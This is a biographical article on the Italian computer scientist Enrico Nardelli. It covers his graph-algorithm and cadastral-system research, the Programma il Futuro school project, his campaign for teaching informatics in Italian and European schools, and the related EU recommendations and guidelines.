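# Enrico Nardelli: informatics professor, advocate of computing education and writer on AI

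## Education, university career and research, 1983 to 2014

Enrico Nardelli is an Italian computer scientist and full professor of informatics at the University of Rome Tor Vergata. For two decades he has argued that schools should teach informatics as a science, and since 2023 he has written often, mostly in Italian, against inflated claims for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). People read him on AI partly because of the offices he has held. He was president of Informatics Europe, the association of European university informatics departments and research laboratories, from 2018 to 2023, and he directs a national laboratory on teaching informatics in schools. His own research, which took up the first twenty years of his career, was on algorithms, databases and the information systems of public bodies, and he is not a machine learning researcher.

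Informatics is the European name for computer science, and Nardelli uses it to mean the scientific discipline, not skill in using devices. GRIN, the Italian association of university professors of informatics, had more than 800 members when he led it. Italian universities run joint informatics laboratories and projects through the CINI consortium.

Most of the dates below come from Nardelli himself, chiefly from his *Curriculum Vitae of Enrico Nardelli* (2024). His university page, *Enrico Nardelli*, has carried a notice since June 2026 that it is no longer maintained. Its text dates from 18 March 2026, when he was still professor at Tor Vergata, director of the school laboratory and past president of Informatics Europe, so it would not show any later change of post. The two documents mostly agree, but they differ on details such as when he began directing the school laboratory. The page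 gives March 2017, while the CV gives November 2019, with a working group before that.

Nardelli graduated in electronic engineering, with a major in computer science, from La Sapienza in Rome in December 1983. He then worked on research contracts for more than five years at La Sapienza, the National Research Council and Tor Vergata. In July 1989 he became a researcher, a rank equivalent to assistant professor, at IASI, the Council's institute for systems analysis and informatics in Rome. He moved to the University of L'Aquila in October 1992. By the end of his ten years there, he was directing a master's programme in informatics with about 1,000 students. Since 2002 he has been in the mathematics department at Tor Vergata.

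### Graph algorithms and data structures

His first papers, from 1985 and 1986, were about what makes a diagram good and how a program can lay one out. By the late 1990s he was working on graphs, which in mathematics are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). In the graphs he studied, each edge has a length.

One example of his research from this period is the problem of finding the most vital edge on the shortest path between two nodes, r and s. If an edge on that path fails, traffic must take another route, which is usually longer. The most vital edge is the one whose failure lengthens the shortest route the most.

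Suppose the graph has two further nodes, a and b, and five edges: r–a, a–s and a–b have length 1, b–s has length 2, and r–b has length 4. The shortest path from r to s goes through a and has length 2. If a–s fails, the shortest path is r–a–b–s, with length 4. If r–a fails, every path from r must start with r–b, and the distance rises to 6, so r–a is the most vital edge.

On a graph this small, one can delete each edge of the path in turn and recompute the shortest path. On a large graph this repeats a lot of work, and Nardelli, Proietti and Widmayer (2000) showed how to avoid it in *A Faster Computation of the Most Vital Edge of a Shortest Path*. Their method starts with two trees, one of the shortest paths from r to every node and one of those from s. Deleting an edge e of the path cuts the first tree in two. The replacement route must cross from r's piece to the other by some surviving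 edge, say from x to y, so its length is the distance from r to x, plus the length of that edge, plus the distance from y to s.

The first of these distances cannot have changed, since x is still attached to r. The last one has not changed either. Call the ends of the deleted edge u and v, with u nearer to r. If the shortest route from y to s ran through that edge, y would be nearer to u than to v. But y is below v in r's tree, which makes it nearer to v. The old distance therefore still holds, and there is no need to recompute a path.

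In the small example, deleting r–a leaves r alone in its piece. The only crossing edge is r–b, and the sum is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. Deleting a–s cuts off s. The only crossing edge is then b–s, and the sum is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

The remaining step is to find the lowest-weight crossing edge for every edge on the path without searching the whole list each time. Nardelli and his co-authors did this with a transmuter, a structure devised by the American computer scientist Robert Tarjan that records which edges outside a tree close a loop with which edges inside it. Weights pass along the structure, and each part keeps only the smallest weight that reaches it.

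The algorithm runs in O(m·α(m,n)) time on a graph with n nodes and m edges, compared with the earlier bound of O(m + n log n) from Malik, Mittal and Gupta. The function α, the inverse of Ackermann's function, grows so slowly that it is at most about 4 for any graph a computer could store, while the base-two logarithm of a million is about 20. The gain is confined to sparse graphs, where m is not much larger than n, because on dense graphs m far exceeds n log n and the old method was about as good. The result relies on a linear-time shortest-path algorithm that Mikkel Thorup had published two years before. The transmuter can reach a size proportional to m·α(m,n), so, as Nardelli and colleagues pointed out, a strictly linear-time algorithm would need a different approach.

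The research applies to communication networks, where links fail temporarily and operators want to know in advance which failure would do the most harm and which route to use instead. The same paper covers a variant in which a message is already on its way when it reaches the broken link. In the example, if link a–s fails, a message at a has to go through b, along a path of length 3 instead of 1. A companion paper, *Finding the Most Vital Node of a Shortest Path* (2003), solves the problem for the failure of a whole node in O(m + n log n) time.

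Nardelli worked on data structures in the same years. Much of this work was for maps and images, which he stored as quadtrees, made by dividing a square into four and dividing again any piece that is not uniform. He also worked on search trees spread over many computers. A search tree is fast only while its branches are roughly equal in depth, and insertions and deletions often make them uneven. Rebalancing is routine on one machine but requires messages between machines when the tree is distributed. The title of a 2002 paper of his gives the result that such trees "can be balanced in O(lg² N) time". When N is a million, lg² N is about 400.

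### Land records in separate offices

The work with the most visible use outside universities concerned the cadastre, the state register of land and buildings. Property sales in Italy require certificates from it, which the buyer pays for. *SICC* (Talamo, Arcieri and colleagues, 1999) cites a decree of December 1993 and a law of February 1994 that led to a new system through which the Ministry of Finance, the municipalities and the notaries would exchange this data electronically. All of them already had computer systems. *Experiences and issues in the realization of e-government services* (Arcieri, Melideo and colleagues, 2002) reports that the solutions then available either required everyone to run the same hardware and software or put one organisation in control of the others.

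Franco Arcieri and Maurizio Talamo developed a system called SICC to get round this, and Nardelli co-authored most of the research papers. The name is short for the Italian for "cadastre–municipalities exchange system". SICC had to keep the separate databases consistent when one of them changed, and to provide proof of what the offices had exchanged.

For the first task, the team used a data warehouse to keep the offices' databases coherent and to manage access to them, as *Coherence Maintainance in Cooperative Information Systems* (2002) describes. Data warehouses usually gather copies of data in one place for analysis. This one holds a minimal set of keys, the identifiers under which the offices file their records, while the offices keep their own databases. The system uses the keys to match entries at the ministry and a town hall that concern the same property, so that a change in one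 can be followed up in the other.

The second task takes longer to explain. Arcieri, Melideo and colleagues (2002), in *A Reference Architecture for the Certification of E-Services*, give the case of a citizen who asks a service centre for a certificate of ownership. The centre prints it, but the data belongs to another agency. Someone has to be able to show that the printed certificate is what the agency sent, and that the agency gets its share of the fees. The exchange runs like this:

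1. The centre's software puts a header in front of the request, with the user, the workstation, the time and the service wanted.
2. A component called the dispatcher reads the header, checks that this user may have this service and that nothing is missing, and forwards the request to the agency.
3. Two probes, sealed devices without keyboard or screen, watch the network links at the two ends. Each picks out the packets that belong to the service, puts the messages back together and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the content.
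4. Both probes send a summary to a controller, which compares them. Matching fingerprints mean that the data arrived as the agency sent it. An answer that only the probe at the receiving end has seen is a forgery.
5. A certification server uses the matched summaries to document that the service took place.

The probes only monitor traffic, so no office had to rewrite its old programs, and an independent third party could run the whole system. This probably made the system acceptable to bodies with no common superior. The certificate covers only delivery, so if an agency's record is wrong, the system certifies a faithful copy of the wrong record. The probes also have to be able to read the traffic. Arcieri and colleagues accepted that the probes would have to work in a radically different way on the public internet, where services often encrypt their connections.

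SICC has been open nationwide through a web interface since September 1998. According to its builders, it handled 800,000 transactions a month in 2001, 60% of all cadastral transactions in Italy. Their figures for September 2001 suggest that certificates issued through it brought in about 20% of the ministry's yearly income from cadastral services. A second system on the same principles, for mountain communities, had cost about 52 million euros by then and reached more than 4,000 of Italy's roughly 8,000 municipalities.

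It is hard to say how much of this work was Nardelli's. The team built its prototypes between 1995 and 1997, before his consultancy for AIPA, the state authority for informatics in public administration, which ran from 1998 to 2000. His CV lists the exchange of cadastral data, registries of personal data and the systems for mountain communities among the subjects of that consultancy. Talamo headed the AIPA programme that included the projects, and he, Arcieri and a third colleague wrote the earliest articles on SICC, from 1998, without Nardelli. It seems fair to credit Nardelli with a part in the later design and in turning a working system into published research, and to credit the group with the original idea.

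### GRIN and the turn to public advocacy

Nardelli moved to Tor Vergata in 2002, and in September of that year he became vice-president of GRIN, with responsibility for teaching. He became its president a year later and held the post until November 2008.

The longest-lasting result of those years was the "Bollino Blu" (blue mark), a quality label for Italian degree courses in informatics. It was formally called a certification of "quality of content", so it concerned what a course taught. Nardelli coordinated its design and operation from 2003 to 2015, well past the end of his presidency. GRIN also helped found EQANIE, a European network for quality assurance in informatics education, and Nardelli sat on its board from 2009 to 2014.

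As president he also wrote and spoke to convince politicians and the press that informatics matters to the culture of an advanced society as well as its industry. In 2006 he coordinated a workshop, "Informatics: Culture and Society", at the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. Industrialists, scientists and politicians from both coalitions attended, and he edited the proceedings for the publisher Carocci. The CV mentions no resulting law or funding. He later took the argument he made there, that informatics belongs to general culture, to schools.

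Meanwhile, his research slowed down. The *Enrico Nardelli* page of the bibliographic database csauthors lists nine papers for 2003, five for 2004 and a total of three for 2005 to 2008. The list is incomplete (it has 105 papers up to 2024, while Nardelli counts more than 150), but missing entries are unlikely to explain such a steep drop.

When he returned to research, he worked between informatics and other fields. A short biography for the arts network Leonardo gives his view that such work is of the utmost importance for the future of informatics. From 2010 to 2012 he coordinated SIMBIOSYS, a national bioinformatics project. One of his papers from that time uses statecharts, a notation from software design, to model how genes switch one another on and off. He also proposed a scheme for classifying interactive digital artworks, and Tor Vergata's list of his publications includes a software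 installation meant to help people reflect on themselves. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) draws on the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who holds that consciousness is integrated information.

From November 2013 he directed a CINI laboratory on informatics for the life sciences, which he had co-founded. In April 2014 he began coordinating Programma il Futuro, the project that brings basic informatics into Italian schools. His next papers on csauthors are from 2017, including one on how primary school teachers understand computational thinking.

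## Bringing informatics into Italian schools, 2014 to 2026

Nardelli and Giorgio Ventre, an engineering professor in Naples, launched Programma il Futuro ("Program the Future") for CINI under a three-year agreement with the education ministry. Its website opened to schools at the end of September 2014. The ministry presented the project to schools, but the money came from companies. In *Conceptions and Misconceptions about Computational Thinking among Italian Primary School Teachers*, Corradini, Lodi and Nardelli (2017) thanked the telephone company TIM, Cisco and the schoolbook publisher De Agostini Scuola, among others. Samsung, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Oracle and Facebook had paid for only the first two school years. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Programma il futuro*, a page on an EU website, lists only the energy company Eni, the software firm Engineering and the hosting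 company Seeweb. In October 2025 CINI and the ministry were renewing their agreement.

Schools can take part for free. Once a school's governing bodies have agreed, one teacher registers on the site, and colleagues who teach the same class can then register too. The basic activity lasts an hour. Pupils typically solve puzzles by joining blocks on a screen, each holding one instruction, and run the result to see whether it solves the puzzle. The format comes from Code.org, an American non-profit that promotes computing in schools. Code.org runs the Hour of Code, a worldwide campaign in which classes try programming for an hour, mostly in one week of December. CINI adapted the material for Italy and added guides and video tutorials. In Programma il Futuro's *Intervista ad Hadi Partovi*, Code.org's founder said that he concentrated on the United States and looked to partners like the Italian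 project for the rest of the world.

The range has since grown. CINI's *Programma il Futuro* (2025), a letter from Nardelli to schools, lists 25 introductory hours and longer courses for every level of school. Schools can also use lessons on responsible behaviour online (seven for primary and five for secondary), five lessons on how a computer works, and a section on data protection made with Italy's privacy regulator. The basic activity, formerly "L'Ora del Codice" (the Hour of Code), is now called "L'Ora dell'InformaticA" (the hour of informatics), with a capital I and A, the Italian initials for artificial intelligence.

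Barbara Demo (2014), of the University of Turin, announced the project on the mailing list of Nexa, a centre for research on the internet and society at the Politecnico di Torino. Most of the replies were congratulations. But Elia Bellussi, president of a small museum of informatics in Piedmont, pointed out that partners had to contribute a rather large sum, which made it hard for non-profit associations like his to become one. Ventre answered that the partner scheme was for companies and that CINI would have to work out something else for associations. Fulvio Corno, of the Politecnico, found the menus hard to use on a tablet, and so possibly for disabled people. He also could not see how registering on the Italian site differed from registering with Code.org. Nardelli changed the menus within a day. Ventre explained that the Italian site linked each teacher to a class and a school, so that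 CINI could guide and support them.

Nobody in that discussion objected to company money as such. The Free Software Foundation had made a related complaint about Code.org. Theaker (2014), in *Celebrate Computer Science Education Week with free software*, regretted that Code.org's website recommended sites promoting proprietary software, which users may not freely study, change or share. The same worry applies to Programma il Futuro, which used Code.org's material and took money from Microsoft and Oracle for two years. But there is little sign that sponsors steered the content. Nardelli ended his emails to the Nexa list by asking people not to send him Word, Excel or PowerPoint files, and the project now runs webinars on free software. Its *Newsletter dicembre 2024* (2024) praised Switzerland for encouraging free software in public offices.

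### Participation

By its own count, Programma il Futuro has reached about three million pupils and 40,000 teachers. It grew fast in its first two school years, when more than a million pupils did 10 million hours of informatics, about ten hours each.

These figures measure participation, probably not very exactly. For its tenth anniversary, Programma il Futuro invited people to register Hour of Code activities that they had held, or only planned, between 5 September and 17 December. One person could register several, as long as each entry had a different name and email address. A total based on these entries can include lessons that never took place and count one teacher as several. If the project also adds up yearly figures, a child who takes part for three years is counted three times. The true number is surely still large, but it does not measure what anyone learned. The project's end-of-year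 awards to schools are also for active and continuous participation.

In 2022 CINI entered the project for Italy's first National Prize for Digital Skills, in the category for schools. The entry, CINI's *Programma il Futuro*, lists as a merit that teachers of any subject can use the material without technical skill or scientific preparation. This probably explains much of the growth. It also means that the 40,000 participating teachers cannot all be counted as trained in informatics.

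### What teachers knew and what pupils learned

In December 2016 the project sent a questionnaire to all 24,939 teachers enrolled in it, and 3,593 answered. Corradini and colleagues took the 972 primary teachers who were in their first year with the project and looked at how they completed the sentence "In my view computational thinking is…". Computational thinking is usually taken to mean the habit of stating problems so that a computer or a person can solve them by explicit steps. After removing blanks and answers such as "interesting", the researchers had 779 definitions. They sorted the ideas in each one into 17 categories and gave points:

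- Two points went to each idea they thought essential: problem solving, a mental process, a sequence of steps, instructions for someone or something to carry out, and the methods of informatics.
- One point went to breaking a problem into parts, logical thinking, abstraction and writing programs.
- Creativity, usefulness in other subjects and a few similar ideas scored nothing.
- Using devices, or thinking mechanically like a computer, cost a point.

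A definition needed six points to be acceptable and eight to be good. Only 84 of the 779 (10.8%) were acceptable, and eight of those were good.

The researchers marked the definitions strictly. Defining computational thinking as solving a problem through a sequence of steps earned only four points, so they counted the 88 answers of this kind as misconceptions, although many people in the field would accept them. About 43% of the definitions contained at least two of the essential ideas. But many of the acceptable answers clearly followed the wording of the project's website, so they did not always show that the teacher understood the concept. The answers to the simpler questions are easier to interpret. Only 17% of the teachers agreed that being able to use devices means having developed computational thinking. A large majority did not feel adequately prepared to develop it in their pupils,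 and training was by far their most frequent request. All the teachers had chosen to join the project and to answer the questions, so other teachers probably knew less.

*An Investigation of Italian Primary School Teachers' View on Coding and Programming* (Corradini, Lodi and Nardelli, 2018) used the same 972 teachers' questionnaires again. Of the 758 teachers who answered whether coding differs from writing programs, 60% said no and 40% said yes. When asked to define coding, 41% of those who gave a relevant answer didn't connect it with programming, and wrote instead about problem solving, logic or fun. The confusion may come partly from language, because Italian schools use "programmazione" for lesson planning, and primary teachers hold a weekly "hour of programming" to agree on what they will teach.

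The researchers counted "yes" as the wrong answer. This seems harsh, since they reported that specialists disagree about the two words and that some use "coding" only for the stage of writing the program down.

Both surveys covered teachers who were just starting in the project, so they describe its starting point rather than its effect. For pupils, the best evidence is a comparison of two ways to teach iteration, the repetition of instructions. To draw a staircase of five steps, a child can place ten blocks, "right, up, right, up" and so on, or put "right, up" inside a block that repeats them five times.

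*Learning Iteration for Grades 2-3* (Nardelli, Lacchia and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of teaching iteration. Eight university teams recruited primary teachers in two rounds during 2022 and divided them into two groups of nearly equal size. All the classes had two lessons on sequences of instructions, took the same test on them, and then spent two to four hours on iteration. One group of teachers used Code.org's standard puzzles. The other used Use-Modify-Create, in which children first run and alter projects prepared for them, and then make their own. All the children then took the same test on iteration.

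In the small first round, 13 of 22 teachers finished, with 184 children. The Use-Modify-Create group did worse on two questions, one about repeating a single instruction and one about repeating a pair, and better on a question about two repetitions in a row. But children in that group had already had more trouble with two questions in the test before the iteration lessons, so the groups may have differed from the start.

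The second round had 93 teachers and 1,434 pupils. *Puzzle-based vs UMC approaches for learning iteration in grade 3* (2025) gives the same numbers for its full analysis. Both methods worked, though pupils who had done puzzles scored slightly higher and participants slightly preferred Use-Modify-Create.

This is fairly good evidence that ordinary primary teachers can give a short course on Code.org's platform and that eight-year-olds learn something definite from it. It is weaker evidence of how much they learn, because the initial test covered sequences but not iteration, and both groups had lessons. It is also of little use for judging the effect of a single Hour of Code, since every class had at least four hours, or what the children remembered a year later.

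### The argument over "coding"

By the time of these studies, Nardelli had begun to object to the words being used to introduce informatics in schools. The government's 2015 digital plan for schools used the English word "coding", untranslated. In early 2018 the European Commission proposed programming classes in all schools, and Nardelli replied that autumn with a series of newspaper and magazine articles.

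His main complaint was that coding is a part of informatics and a poor name for the whole. In *Coding or informatics*, Nardelli (2018) compared teaching coding to teaching someone to build a bridge, and teaching informatics to teaching them to design it as well. A designer has to balance competing needs, which requires knowledge the builder can do without. In another article he likened the confusion to mistaking multiplication tables for mathematics. He thought pupils should also learn, for example, how the internet works and what data analysis can do to individuals and society, even if they never write code afterwards.

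He also disliked the slogan that coding is "the new English". He argued that programming languages have nothing like the flexibility of a spoken language or its references to lived experience, and that the comparison reduces a science with its own concepts to a tool for other work.

A further argument was that machines have usually replaced the most basic workers first, so a school that trains only coders may be preparing them for work that will disappear. Another, tactical argument was that parents and politicians take "coding" to mean writing computer code, whatever enthusiasts mean by it, and can then ask why children should learn it if AI will soon write all the software. Nardelli was already reporting that question in October 2018.

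His case against "computational thinking" is similar. He and his co-authors accepted the phrase as a description of how a computer scientist thinks, but they opposed making it a subject separate from informatics. They pointed out that schools do not teach "linguistic thinking" or "mathematical thinking" as subjects with their own body of knowledge and tests. They thought a separate subject would do informatics more harm than good in the long run.

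Readers on social media criticized Nardelli for setting coding against informatics. He answered that coding is part of informatics, and that he did not object to calling uses of informatics in other subjects "coding" as long as people made clear that it was still informatics. Mathematics, he wrote, remains mathematics when doctors use it. He also anticipated the objection that some famous programmers and founders never studied informatics formally, arguing that they are exceptions and that a country cannot plan mass education around them.

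It is hard to dispute that programming is only part of informatics, but less clear that the label "coding" does the damage Nardelli feared. In the 2018 survey, 12% of the teachers who equated coding with programming gave an acceptable definition of computational thinking, against 10% of those who saw a difference. The researchers took this as a small point in favour of the first group, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Nardelli's own project had also brought the Hour of Code to Italy under that name and was still using it in late 2024. The name can be defended as a way to get informatics into classrooms, but using it must have helped to spread the word he was arguing against.

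He was also less careful when claiming benefits in newspapers than in research papers. In September 2018 he wrote that early experiments suggested informatics at school improves results in other subjects. A year earlier, he and his co-authors had written that there was no support for the claim that skills transfer spontaneously between fields. The two statements are compatible if the new experiments were good, but he did not describe them.

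### The laboratory and its curriculum

CINI formed a working group on informatics in schools in March 2017 and made it a national laboratory, with Nardelli as director, in November 2019. According to CINI's *Il Laboratorio Nazionale Informatica e Scuola*, the laboratory has 33 university nodes and 75 academics. They work on the curriculum, teaching methods, teacher training and explaining informatics to the public. The laboratory also manages Programma il Futuro.

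CINI's main contribution on curriculum was a proposal to the education ministry that covered schools from primary level up. University lecturers in informatics wrote it with educationalists and school teachers, and it was circulating by January 2018. *Visual and unplugged coding lessons with smart toys* (2022) used the proposal to plan lessons without computers, and quotes its goals for the end of primary school. Pupils should understand that an algorithm describes a procedure precisely enough for a machine to carry it out, and that a program expresses an algorithm in a programming language. They should be able to read and write simple programs, and to explain by logical reasoning why a program achieves its purpose.

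When Nardelli (2018) posted an article on digital skills to the Nexa list, Giacomo Tesio replied that the proposal had at first seemed like excellent science fiction, too advanced for primary school. On reflection, he admired it and wanted such a school for his daughters. But he feared it would be a "titanic" task to train a generation of teachers who could teach informatics without making it rigid and hateful.

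The laboratory has worked on this through courses for teachers and ITADINFO, an Italian conference on teaching informatics. Programma il Futuro reported on one edition, probably 2024, which had three parallel sessions and a closing session for everyone on generative AI and teaching informatics.

### The National Guidelines of 2026

On 27 January 2026 the Official Gazette published new National Guidelines, the state curriculum for preschool, primary and lower secondary school. They make informatics part of primary and lower secondary teaching from the 2026/27 school year. In *Informatics as a scientific discipline officially enters Italian schools*, Nardelli (2026) called this a historic step and traced it to the workshop he coordinated in parliament in 2006. In November 2023 the EU Council had also recommended better teaching of digital skills, so it is difficult to say how much the Italian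 campaign achieved by itself.

According to Nardelli, the Guidelines require pupils to learn how digital systems work and what they can and cannot do, so that these systems benefit society and do not become instruments of exclusion or oppression. Pupils should also learn the principle that people must keep control of computer-based decisions that can significantly affect someone's life. The aim is for children to understand and judge digital technology and, where necessary, create it.

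Informatics is split between two existing subjects, with the more abstract and conceptual content in mathematics and the more concrete and applied content in technology. Nardelli says a new subject would have needed a more complicated legislative procedure. He presents the result as a success, but it is a compromise, because he had argued since 2018 for informatics to be a subject in its own right, on a par with mathematics and physics.

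In primary schools the split may matter little, because most teachers take a class for several subjects. It is riskier in lower secondary schools, where different teachers can take the two halves. Attaching informatics to technology also has an awkward precedent. Corradini and colleagues noted in 2018 that this had been done for a short time in primary schools, and that teachers had mostly used it to show children how to use drawing programs and word processors.

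They also explained why so few teachers know the subject. Italy has required primary teachers to have a degree in primary education only since 2002, and before that a specialised high school diploma was enough. Informatics was not in the national curriculum, so the degree did not cover it either. In their sample, 85% of the teachers were over 40, and most had probably qualified with the diploma.

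Nardelli considers teacher training the real test of the reform and uses England as a warning, though he refers to it as the United Kingdom. Computing became compulsory in England in 2014, but by 2017 schools still lacked the trained teachers to put much of the curriculum into practice. In 2019 the government set up a National Centre for Computing Education with £82 million, and it has kept funding it despite cuts elsewhere.

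Nardelli reports that deadlines and organisational limits kept Italy from using money from its post-pandemic recovery plan to build an efficient system of training in informatics. He expects the reform to need at least ten years and support from all parties, and he has offered the universities' help. The 75 academics in his laboratory could design courses and prepare trainers, but they could hardly train a whole country's teachers themselves, so without a large public programme most schools will probably depend on ready-made lessons like those Programma il Futuro already supplies.

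## Informatics Europe and the European campaign, 2008 to 2026

While arguing for informatics in Italian schools, Nardelli also worked at the European level. He joined the board of Informatics Europe in September 2008, two months before his term as president of GRIN ended.

Informatics Europe grew out of a summit in Zurich in October 2005, where heads of informatics departments from across Europe met for the first time, according to the association's *Mission and History*. They agreed they needed a body like the American Computing Research Association (CRA), but one that dealt with teaching as well as research. Informatics Europe had about 120 members in 2017 and has about 200 now.

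Nardelli was treasurer of Informatics Europe from 2011 to 2013 and vice-president from 2013 to 2015. After two years off the board, he was elected president at the general assembly in Lisbon in October 2017. He took office in January 2018 and served until December 2023, when Jean-Marc Jézéquel of the University of Rennes succeeded him. As of 2026, Nardelli is still on the board ex officio as past president.

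The president has limited power. According to Informatics Europe (2017), the president, two vice-presidents and the treasurer run the association with its executive director, while the other board members look after particular projects. A president can set priorities and speak for the association in Brussels, but has no authority over the member departments, let alone schools.

Nardelli clearly led the yearly summit in those six years, coordinating it each time. The one in Lisbon, just before his term, drew nearly 120 people, mostly deans and department heads. Informatics Europe also publishes data on informatics degrees, which now cover 14 academic years and 25 countries. Nardelli had helped with an earlier annual report on university education between 2012 and 2015, but the data work began before his presidency and has continued since, so the credit belongs mainly to the association. He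 was more directly involved in education policy, as the association's representative in a coalition on school informatics.

### Women in informatics degrees

The association's data show that few women study informatics. *Report on Female Participation in Informatics degrees in Europe* (D'Angelo, Catarci and colleagues, 2024) uses the data to track the share of women from 2010 to 2022. Andrea D'Angelo, of the University of L'Aquila, did the work on a grant from EUGAIN, a European network for gender balance in informatics. Nardelli was one of five other participants. The report came out after his presidency and is not an association publication.

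D'Angelo and colleagues looked only at research universities and kept only the series with a figure for every year, which excluded Czechia, France, Greece and Lithuania. They grouped the remaining countries into three bands by income per head. In all three, women made up between 15% and 20% of bachelor's students. In the richest band, the share rose from about 13% in 2010 to about 20%. Shares were usually higher at master's level, between 20% and 25% in two of the bands. Romania was the only country to reach 30% at bachelor's level, and Estonia passed 40% at master's level.

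When they divided the countries into four groups by income instead, the poorest group had the highest share of women. Drawing on earlier research, they suggested that stereotypes such as "maths is not for girls" are stronger in rich countries, and that economic pressure pushes women in poorer countries towards technical fields. They did not test either explanation. The pattern rests on six countries at most, and it was much weaker in the three-band comparison, where the poorest band was only about five points ahead.

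The association's own figures are no more encouraging. *Bachelor-Level Informatics Education in Europe* (2025) covers 24 countries from 2018/19 to 2022/23, almost exactly the period of Nardelli's presidency. According to Informatics Europe's summary, women rarely exceeded 35% of students, and their share of degrees awarded rose in only about half the countries. An association of university departments could hardly have changed this in five years, since most students choose their subject before they meet a university lecturer. This is one argument for teaching informatics to everyone at school, so that girls try it before they can opt out.

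### Informatics for All

Informatics Europe had been studying school informatics since 2012, and Nardelli was in the working group behind its 2017 report on the subject, *Informatics Education in Europe: Are We All in the Same Boat?* *Informatics Education for School*, a 2023 article by Caspersen, Gal-Ezer and colleagues, says the report's findings led three organisations to form the Informatics for All coalition. The founders were Informatics Europe, CEPIS (which represents national informatics societies) and the ACM Europe Council, the European branch of the Association for Computing Machinery. IFIP, an international federation of informatics societies, joined later. Nardelli belonged to two of the three founders, as he was also an elected member of the ACM Europe Council at the time. Informatics Europe dates the coalition from 2017, while Nardelli's CV gives March 2018.

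The coalition wants all pupils to study informatics as a separate subject from an early age, and wants teachers of other subjects to use informatics in their lessons. Its Rome Declaration, which calls for informatics in school curricula at all levels, had 272 signatories by May 2022. That is a small number for a continent-wide campaign, and the coalition has had more effect through its expert documents.

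The most important of these is the Informatics Reference Framework for School of February 2022, by Caspersen, Diethelm and colleagues (2022). Michael Caspersen, a Danish specialist in informatics education, chaired the eight-member committee, which included Nardelli. The committee set five aims for pupils by the end of upper secondary school: to use digital tools responsibly and creatively, understand the principles of informatics, solve problems with algorithms and programs, build computational models, and discuss the ethical and social issues that computing raises.

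The committee then divided the subject into 11 core topics: data and information, algorithms, programming, computing systems, networks and communication, human-computer interaction, design and development, digital creativity, modelling and simulation, privacy, safety and security, and responsibility and empowerment. Each has a one-sentence description and some sample outcomes for three stages of school. For data and information, the samples are roughly these:

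- By the end of primary school, pupils can identify ways in which computers acquire and store data. They can display data in different forms and draw conclusions from it.
- By the end of lower secondary school, they can process data to make it more useful, for example easier to search. They can describe what makes data good and recognise problems such as bias.
- By the end of upper secondary school, they can explain why some data needs protection and how to provide it, including with backups. They can also describe ethical concerns about collecting data and ways to enforce ethical principles.

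Young children might, for instance, record the playground temperature with a sensor and graph it. A few years later, they could ask whether a sensor in full sun gives a fair reading. By the end of school, they might discuss who may keep the data their phones record about their movements.

The committee put AI under computing systems and said pupils should compare it with human intelligence and learn about its uses and limits. Nine months before ChatGPT appeared, the committee wrote that machine learning systems could already reliably do some things that only people could do before.

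The framework sets only minimum requirements because the EU leaves education to its member states, whose languages, traditions and school systems differ widely. Caspersen and his co-authors wanted each country to write its own curriculum while sharing a view of the subject and its vocabulary. Informatics communities in 14 countries commented on a draft. The committee also kept the wording short and general so that it would not date quickly. But this means a country can say it follows the framework while teaching very little. The committee recommended that informatics be compulsory from primary school, with a standing similar to that of mathematics and language, but set no teaching hours.

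### The Council recommendation of 2023

Action 10 of the European Commission's Digital Education Action Plan for 2021 to 2027 focuses on high-quality computing education at all levels. In slides for the association's 2022 summit, Nardelli (2022) presented the framework as a response to that action.

In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a recommendation on digital skills. A footnote used the framework's wording to define informatics as a distinct scientific discipline with "its own concepts, methods, body of knowledge, and open issues". National ministers, meeting as the Council of the EU, adopted the recommendation on 23 November 2023 and kept the definition. This is the clearest sign that the coalition influenced EU policy. Informatics for All singled out the definition as important in *European Recommendation on Informatics Education at School* (2023), but did not mention there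 that the wording was largely its own.

In *Improving the provision of digital skills and competences in education and training* (2024), the Council of the European Union recommends that member states provide high-quality education in "informatics or computational thinking" from the start of compulsory schooling, with clear learning objectives, dedicated time and structured assessment. It also recommends that states use qualified teachers, do more to recruit and train them, and encourage a better balance of girls and boys.

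The recommendation is not binding. Each state decides how to carry it out and faces no penalty for ignoring it. The Commission intends to report on progress within five years, by November 2028.

In *The European Recommendation on Teaching Informatics in Schools*, Nardelli (2023) called the recommendation a historic turning point, while acknowledging that education remains a national matter. He also used it in Italy to ask that a national centre like England's receive some of the 1.1 billion euros the recovery plan had set aside for scientific, digital and language skills.

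His summary left out the phrase "or computational thinking" and the provision that states may teach informatics across the curriculum instead of as a specific subject. The Commission had mentioned computational thinking as another name for informatics, but in the Council's version it reads as an alternative, and Nardelli had long opposed making it a separate subject. A government could therefore follow the recommendation without doing what he wanted. Italy's National Guidelines, which divide informatics between mathematics and technology, are compatible with the recommendation.

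### Teaching digital skills across subjects

The Council also recommended that states expand, where appropriate, the teaching of digital skills within other subjects. The case for this is mainly practical. Pupils can learn to judge a website while researching a historical event, or to use a spreadsheet while recording an experiment, and the school does not need to find room for another subject. Most member states also have trouble recruiting, keeping and preparing specialist teachers, especially in informatics, so many schools may be unable to teach a separate subject even if the curriculum includes one.

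But this approach requires some training for every teacher, and it is better suited to teaching pupils to use tools than to understand them. A history teacher has little reason to explain how a search engine ranks its results. *European Digital Transformation Needs Indicators of Informatics Competence* (McGettrick, Caspersen and colleagues, 2024), an article Nardelli co-wrote, quoted Commission staff making a similar point, that the emphasis on digital literacy had not fully equipped pupils to create and control digital content.

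The coalition accepts that informatics belongs in other subjects too, as long as pupils also study it separately. McGettrick and his co-authors gave the example of predators and prey. The equations for how the two populations rise and fall are too hard for most pupils, but a simulation makes the process much easier to understand. To write the simulation themselves, pupils need to have learned some programming first. This seems a good reason for both kinds of teaching, but schools short of hours and trained teachers will still have to choose between them.

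### The expert group and its guidelines

The Council had welcomed a Commission plan to write voluntary guidelines for teachers. The Commission set up a group of 25 members from 14 countries for this work, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on high-quality informatics education in preparation* (2024). Nardelli joined the group in June 2024 to represent Informatics Europe. At least four of the eight people who wrote the framework took part, including Caspersen, though outside consultants led the work.

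The group finished its text in October 2025, and the European Commission released it on 5 March 2026, along with guidelines on disinformation, AI and digital education content. *Guidelines for teaching informatics* (2026) is a practical handbook with chapters on building foundations, helping all pupils succeed, teaching methods, assessment and teachers' own development. Each chapter includes research findings, examples from schools and ideas for lessons.

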